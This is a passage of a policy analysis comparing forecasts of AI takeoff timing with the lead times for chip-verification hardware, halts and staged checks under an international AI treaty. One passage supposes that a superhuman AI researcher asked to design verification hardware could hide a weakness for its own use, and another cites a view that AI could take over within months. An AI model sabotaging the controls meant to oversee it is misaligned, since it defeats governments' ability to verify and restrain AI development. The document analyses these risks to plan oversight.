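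The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change and a shift of similar size in Lifland's forecast. By August, the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives spring 2028.

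In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the date earlier again. The main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

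They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending in a straight line the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the levels of automation that Anthropic reports gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Keeping only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. These methods aren't independent, since most use data from one company.

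Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although the group calls for a pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

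The forecasts in the November update also imply at least a 35–65% chance that the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI lasts less than 14 months. This assumes that no superhuman AI researcher existed on 10 November 2026, in which case any path to top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 must cover the gap in that time. The estimate does not include the remaining time to superintelligence.

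Takeoffs that start earlier may also be shorter. Among the December 2025 simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerated more sharply than the AI 2027 forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. Settings that make AI more helpful before takeoff also tend to make it more helpful afterwards. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that earlier takeoffs would be faster, because a later one would start with far more chips already installed and could therefore be extremely fast.

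### The case that institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organizations change. They contrast this view with two others. Some people, including many heads of AI companies and even some of the industry's strongest critics, expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Others treat today's professions, rules and organizations as fixed and try to make the technology fit them.

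Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so cures wouldn't arrive as quickly as new candidate drugs. They also ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by simulating some of it on computers, and how regulators would have to change. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's risks, a goal they think people neglect in favour of aligning the models.

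The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative, and argue that use lags behind invention, often by decades where mistakes are dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues mostly discuss the time from an AI capability to its effects on society, while the other forecasters' takeoff duration runs from one capability to the next. Both views could be right if a company built superintelligence in 2028 and hospitals took until 2045 to make full use of it. The first date matters more for a treaty that limits training. An AI company also doesn't need a regulator's approval for every experiment, so the medical example applies only weakly to its internal research.

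However, Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about automated research bear on how long takeoff would last. They point out that most tests of progress toward self-improving AI use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between AI's results on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If that gap persists, the step from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher could take a long time.

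Kokotajlo and Lifland had already given a 30% chance that the step would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, partly because code is easier to grade than research. They thought humans would then need about 2 to 15 years to solve it. A fivefold speed-up would cut 15 years to three. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably question that speed-up too, if it depends on people having enough good ideas to keep the coders busy.

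The rejected papers don't contradict METR's estimate, because agents that can't produce a good paper alone can still make a company's human researchers much faster. The papers also don't show how long this weakness will last, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment as models improve.

### The durations side by side

The first five rows start at full automation of coding and end at superintelligence. The other rows use different start or end points and can't be converted to this range without further guesses.

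| Source | Start and end | Duration | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, scenario | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | 9 months | One storyline |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, fixed chips | Same | About 1 year | 80% range from 3 months to over 70 years |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's settings | Automated coder to superintelligence | Median over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 |
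| Same, with Lifland's adjustments | Same | Median 1–3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| *AI 2027* slowed to 65% of its pace | Full coding automation to superintelligence | About 1.5 years | None given |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI | Under 14 months | At least 35–65% likely |
| Davidson and Houlden, fixed chips | Full automation of AI research to 3 years' further progress | Probably under 1 year | Ten years' progress in that time is somewhat unlikely |
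| *GATE* | None comparable | None | None |

The row for the slowed scenario comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch its takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the AI Futures Project had raised the figure to 70–90%.

This tests the scenario only for the years before takeoff, by comparing its predictions about measures such as benchmark scores and revenue with what happened. The most relevant measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was well behind the others in August. Three months later, it was ahead of the scenario by METR's estimate. Either the speed-up rose very quickly or at least one of the two measurements was very inaccurate.

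The November estimate is also the closest thing to a test of the AI Futures Model, and the model did poorly. Even with the most aggressive forecaster's settings, it had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. The error may be smaller than it looks, because METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall acceleration. If the figure were 1.3, the part due to AI would be only about 1.2.

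Nobody has been able to test the durations themselves, since no AI company has yet replaced its researchers with AI. The first direct evidence on r would be whether progress kept accelerating after a company did so, and in the faster models takeoff would be over within about a year of the replacement.

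## Lead times set against takeoff durations

Verification hardware could be in time in either of two ways. It could be in place before takeoff begins, or it could arrive during takeoff, while AI is still weak enough for the hardware to make a difference. One formula covers both:

margin = S + uD − L

S is the number of years until takeoff begins, D is the number of years it lasts, and L is the lead time if serious work starts today. The variable u is the fraction of takeoff during which newly installed hardware would still be useful. It is less than 1 because, late in takeoff, one company may already have a decisive lead, or its AI may be able to defeat the hardware. A positive margin is the number of years to spare, and a negative margin is how many years late the hardware would be. Each year of delay before work starts reduces the margin by a year.

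### Two illustrative cases

Hardware is useful if it arrives in the first half of takeoff. In the fast case, takeoff begins in one year and lasts one year, so engineers have 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 years, or until mid-2028. In the slow case, takeoff begins in three years and lasts five, so they have 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 years, or until mid-2032.

| Route | Lead time (years) | Margin, fast case | Margin, slow case |
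|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0.5 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| Retrofit | 3 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Hardware built into new chips | 5.8 | −4.3 | −0.3 |

The lead times for retrofits and new chips are the midpoints of Petrie and Aarne's ranges. The half-year lead time for firmware is a rough guess between the month or two a simple update takes and the year Petrie expected a licensing scheme to take.

Only one of the six results is in doubt when the full ranges are used. In the fast case, a retrofit would be late even if it took the minimum of two years, and new chips would be at least 2.2 years late. In the slow case, a retrofit would be in time even if it took four years, but new chips could be anywhere from 2.4 years late to 1.8 years early. They would more likely be late, because NVIDIA's release schedule suggests 90% coverage around the end of 2033, about a year and a half after the deadline.

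Some published estimates are longer. Scher and Thiergart allow up to three years for licensing firmware, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* allows up to eight for a tamper-evident retrofit. Either estimate would turn a positive margin in the table negative.

The positive margins for firmware also offer limited reassurance, because firmware alone gives little protection against a state that has the chips in its own buildings. By mid-2027, a government could therefore have a useful check on its own companies but nothing it could rely on against a rival state.

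### Margins under current forecasts

Eli Lifland's forecast went from better than the slow case to worse than the fast case within a year. The table uses mid-2032 and a two-year takeoff for his December 2025 forecast, and mid-2027 and a one-year takeoff for his November 2026 update.

| Forecast | S | D | Firmware | Retrofit | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 5.5 | 2 | +6.0 | +3.5 | +0.7 |
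| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.6 | −1.9 | −4.7 |

Takeoff starts with an automated coder in the first row and with a superhuman AI researcher in the second. The one-year duration is an assumption, because the November update gives no median for the time to superintelligence.

The retrofit would still be late under the other methods that Lifland and colleagues tried. Their latest date for a superhuman AI researcher under those methods is mid-2028, which would make a three-year retrofit a year late. They also cite a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone is enough to drive takeoff. The retrofit would then be two years late even if the whole takeoff could be spent on it.

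Other forecasters give dates for the end of takeoff rather than its start. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If that means the start of 2030, a retrofit begun today would be ready almost exactly when takeoff finished. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, which would leave time to deploy little except firmware.

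In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about delaying superintelligence by agreement, gave a range of 1 to 10 years for companies to build AI smarter than humans. No hardware would be ready at the short end of that range, but at the long end, with a five-year takeoff, even new chips would be ready with 1.7 years to spare.

### Which input matters most

A one-year change in S or L changes the margin by a year, but a one-year change in D changes it by only half a year if u is 0.5. S is also the least stable input. The AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast date for full coding automation by three to five years in December 2025, then moved it closer in 2026. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne's range for a retrofit spans only two years.

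Whether a given kind of hardware is ready in time therefore depends most on when takeoff starts. This table shows the earliest takeoff for which each route would be ready, with u at 0.5.

| Takeoff duration | Retrofit is in time if takeoff starts after | New chips are in time if takeoff starts after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Mid-2029 | Spring 2032 |
| 3 years | Mid-2028 | Spring 2031 |
| 5 years | Mid-2027 | Spring 2030 |
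| 10 years | Already in time | Autumn 2027 |

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will soon automate open-ended research. Someone who agrees might expect something like the bottom row, in which case both routes could be ready even if takeoff began next year.

The usable fraction, u, matters more in a long takeoff, and 0.5 is only a placeholder. Suppose takeoff consists of ten doublings in AI's research speed, and hardware has to arrive before the fifth is complete. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, the first five take 17 of the 19 months, so u is almost 0.9. If each later one instead takes 20% longer, the first five take 45 months of a 13-year takeoff, so u is about 0.3. The usable times, 1.4 and 3.7 years, therefore differ much less than the total durations.

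S and D also tend to move together. Simulations by the AI Futures Project suggest that earlier takeoffs are faster. If so, a takeoff that starts early will usually also leave less time to deploy the hardware once it is under way.

Policymakers can choose the route, but they can't change S or D without slowing AI down. Switching from new chips to a retrofit saves 2.8 years, and switching from a retrofit to firmware saves another 2.5, with some loss of security. If even the best available route has a negative margin, policymakers could start work before there is an agreement, use AI to speed up the engineering, accept weaker checks for a while, or halt AI development until the hardware is ready.

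### Building dormant features into chips now

CNAS argued in 2024 that security features in the most powerful chips "need not be used immediately". Governments could require chip makers to include the features now, to be turned on when an agreement calls for them. Most of the design work and the slow spread of these chips through the fleet would then be finished before anyone signed, leaving only activation.

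NVIDIA's location software, which reused signing hardware already in the chips, shows how much time this can save.

If chip makers had started when CNAS published its report in January 2024, a lead time of 5.8 years would end in autumn 2029, 2.9 years from now. New chips would then arrive 2.6 years early in the slow case, instead of slightly late, but still 1.4 years late in the fast case. A program that starts today can't recover the nearly three years since then, so dormant features in new silicon mainly help if takeoff is slow or begins in the 2030s.

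The main difficulty is that designers would have to guess what a future treaty will check. Ansari warns governments against passing laws that assume the existence of mechanisms that are still being researched, because nobody could enforce such laws and regulators would lose credibility. An unused feature may also have flaws that nobody finds until it is needed. Foreign buyers would suspect that the United States could use a dormant licence check to disable their hardware.

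Governments could avoid much of the guessing by requiring only parts that many schemes would need. These might include secure storage for keys, connections for an added verification chip, and a way for an approved outside device to read the AI chip's memory. Inviting attacks early could expose hidden flaws, and CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of today's chips. The off-switch is harder to make acceptable, so designers could leave it out and include only functions that report on the chip's use, which is enough for verification but not for enforcement.

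The same idea works for verification devices outside the chip. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says that researchers are developing pilot systems to make claims about AI provable. For example, a company might prove that certain chips are only running finished models, or that the model on them has passed particular safety tests. Amodo develops verification hardware, so it has an interest in the idea. Even so, an early start on these devices would save more time than an early start on new silicon, because they don't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

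### How long chip manufacturing stays concentrated

Another reason to start early, according to Ansari, is that governments can require a feature in nearly all new AI chips only while a few companies in a few countries make them. As chip factories spread, buyers who dislike the feature will be able to get chips without it. Even if governments could still impose a mandate, it would become less useful as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a cheater needs and new training methods let developers spread the work across distant sites.

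Ansari estimates that this window closes around 2032 in the pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one. Ansari also estimates that development and adoption together take 5.5 to 8 years, which leaves "essentially no margin for delay". Chip makers would have had to begin between early 2024 and mid-2026 to finish by the start of 2032, and have to begin between early 2028 and mid-2030 to finish by the start of 2036.

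The boundaries are scenarios rather than calculated results, and the evidence behind them is mixed. Ansari cites one assessment that China is years or even decades from making advanced chips without foreign help, and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, with one run exchanging updates only once every 38 minutes. Those models are still small, and it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with frontier models.

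A mandate could also shorten the window. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. A security feature that buyers distrust could have a similar effect.

However, the growth of China's chip industry would matter less if China were a party to the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about *AI 2040*, points out that the companies and factories that matter are all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. The two governments could therefore impose a mandate together even if neither could alone. This would fail only if advanced factories spread to countries outside both groups. Ansari's window is therefore a strong argument for haste if the United States plans to act alone, but a weaker one if it plans a joint treaty with China.

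The window of concentrated manufacturing also matters mostly if takeoff is slow. In the fast case, takeoff ends around the end of 2028, well before either boundary. In the slow case, the usable part of takeoff ends in mid-2032, shortly after the pessimistic boundary. If takeoff comes later or lasts longer, the end of concentrated manufacturing could be the earlier deadline.

### Using AI to speed up the engineering

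AI progress that shortens the time available could also speed up the work. AI can help most with tasks that engineers do on computers, such as writing firmware, designing and simulating circuits, and searching for security flaws. Checking a design, often the largest part of a chip project, suits AI particularly well because much of it has clear right answers.

AI can shorten the physical stages much less. Wafers would still spend months in the factory, technicians would still have to install devices, and owners would still have to find power for new chips.

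Scher and Thiergart estimate that a processor installed beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. For new silicon, a reasonable estimate is 18 to 24 months for design, another 13 to 15 months from tape-out to shipping, and 30 more months to reach 90% coverage. The table shows the lead times if AI speeds up only the development of the add-on processor and the design of the new chip.

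| Speed-up | Processor beside existing chips (years) | New silicon at 90% coverage (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2–3 | 5.1–5.8 |
| 1.7× | 1.6–2.2 | 4.5–4.9 |
| 5× | 1.2–1.4 | 3.9–4.2 |
| Instant design | 1 | 3.6–3.8 |

The 1.7 figure is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic, and 5 is the initial speed-up in the AI 2027 forecast. Both figures are for AI research, and nobody has measured how much AI speeds up the development of secure hardware. The figures for new silicon are optimistic because they assume a chip generation is ready to accept the design and that every maker switches at once.

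In the fast case, a new chip would be more than two years late even if design were instant. The retrofitted add-on processor would be finished 0.1 to 0.3 years before the deadline if AI sped up the work fivefold, but 0.1 to 0.7 years late if the speed-up were 1.7-fold.

However, the forecasters expect a fivefold speed-up at the start of takeoff, which is a year away in the fast case. By then, a team using today's tools would have only six months of work left.

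A deeper objection is that AI would be helping to design the hardware meant to keep it under control. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to ensure that a superhuman AI researcher does what they want. If such a system designed the verification device, it could hide a weakness for its own use. A rival government would also worry that the other side's AI had planted a weakness for its makers to use.

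Engineers could reduce these risks by keeping the device simple and its design public, so that each country could check it with its own experts and AI. They could also use today's models as much as possible, before more capable ones make the problem worse. These steps would address much of the suspicion between governments, but would not fully protect against an AI system clever enough to fool both sides' reviewers. That is a reason to finish the design before takeoff instead of relying on AI to do it quickly during takeoff.

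### Starting with weaker checks

A treaty can begin before its final verification system is ready. By mid-2028, the deadline in the fast case, governments could have chip registries, inspectors, licensing firmware and quite possibly seals and cameras. By the deadline in the slow case, they could also have had retrofits for two and a half years. CNAS proposed a similar sequence for chip security.

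Ansari suggests building the institutions in layers too. Governments would first regulate their own companies using cloud providers' records and customer checks. Pairs of countries would then add export controls and location tracking. A multilateral treaty with on-chip metering would come last, after six to eight years or more. Ansari compares this to nuclear arms control, saying that US-Soviet agreements came before the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison is shaky, since that treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the two countries first agreed to limit their strategic weapons. Starting with domestic rules would still be useful, because they would produce records and trained inspectors that a later treaty could use.

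Another way to stage verification is to collect evidence now and examine it later. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, network taps capture the evidence, and a separate system with no outside connection evaluates random samples of it. The operator has to commit to its records beforehand, for example by handing over their hashes, so it can't rewrite them when the verifier picks a sample. The taps could therefore start working before the parties agree on who should build the evaluation system or where to put it. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical, the design could also use them to prove statements without revealing the data behind them.

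However, evidence found two years late won't deter a country that expects secret training to give it a decisive lead. Weak checks could also create false confidence, and a government that benefits from the gaps may keep finding reasons to delay stronger checks.

The parties could limit this danger by keeping large clusters switched off unless inspectors could check them. They would relax the rules as better verification devices arrived, which would give both sides a reason to install them. Delays in deployment would then cost the owners of idle chips money instead of making cheating easier.

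Several weak checks can also add up to a strong one. If three methods each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But a state that hides a whole data center defeats the taps, the power sensors and the firmware together, so at least one method should work without access to the site, such as satellite images or whistleblowers.

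### Halting first and verifying afterwards

If governments halt the development of more capable AI for H years, the margin rises by H, because engineers gain that much time and lead times stay the same. In the fast case, a halt would have to last 1.5 years for a retrofit to be ready and 4.3 years for new chips.

Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty around this approach. David (in Somerville) (2026) explains in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. Once ready, those tools would let the data centers turn back on. Governments could therefore sign before the hardware existed, and the lead time would determine how long the chips stayed idle.

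In the scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They move their chips to sites that both can audit. The blog Astral Codex Ten says the technology for monitoring these sites would take one to two years to get ready. This is shorter than Petrie and Aarne's estimate for retrofits, partly because it doesn't clearly include the time to install the equipment everywhere. The blog's author also wrote part of the scenario and has recommended grants for groups building the technology.

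Slowing AI development has gained some support in the industry. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments made in September by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Christiano calls for a pause, as do Lifland and colleagues.

Critics doubt that a halt would last. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the people who wrote the scenario each give their plan only a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Astral Codex Ten gives real examples of agreements that didn't last, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

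A 48% risk over ten years is about 6% a year if the risk is constant. The chance of failure would then be about 9% in the 1.5 years needed for a retrofit and 25% in the 4.3 years needed for new chips. The true risk is probably higher, because a halt without good verification would make each side more suspicious and leave expensive chips idle. Still, the objection is much weaker against a short halt than a long one, so a government that wants to halt first should plan to reopen data centers with retrofits rather than wait for new chips.

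A failed halt could also leave the world worse off. If factories kept up their current pace, the world's computing power would quadruple in 18 months, and if the halt then failed, both sides would resume the race with far more chips. To prevent this, the agreement could cap production or require new chips to go directly to guarded storage or audited sites. A cap would slow the spread of chips with built-in verification, but this would matter less during a halt, because inspectors could keep the old chips switched off.

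Hidden chips would be harder to deal with. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If China has 10% of the world's computing power, the missing 1.5% of its chips would be about 57,000 H100-equivalents. Running at full speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft treaty bans training, in about five hours, and 10²⁷ in less than seven months. *AI 2040* nevertheless calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

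That calculation depends on how much the hidden project's researchers already know. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Researchers using a hidden cluster would then have much less to discover. A halt would therefore gain the most time if it began before takeoff, which by their forecast leaves about a year at most to start one.

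Which countries take part also matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even added to the time available in the fast case, that is too short for a retrofit. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up, which is about enough time to install retrofits but less than half the time needed for new chips.
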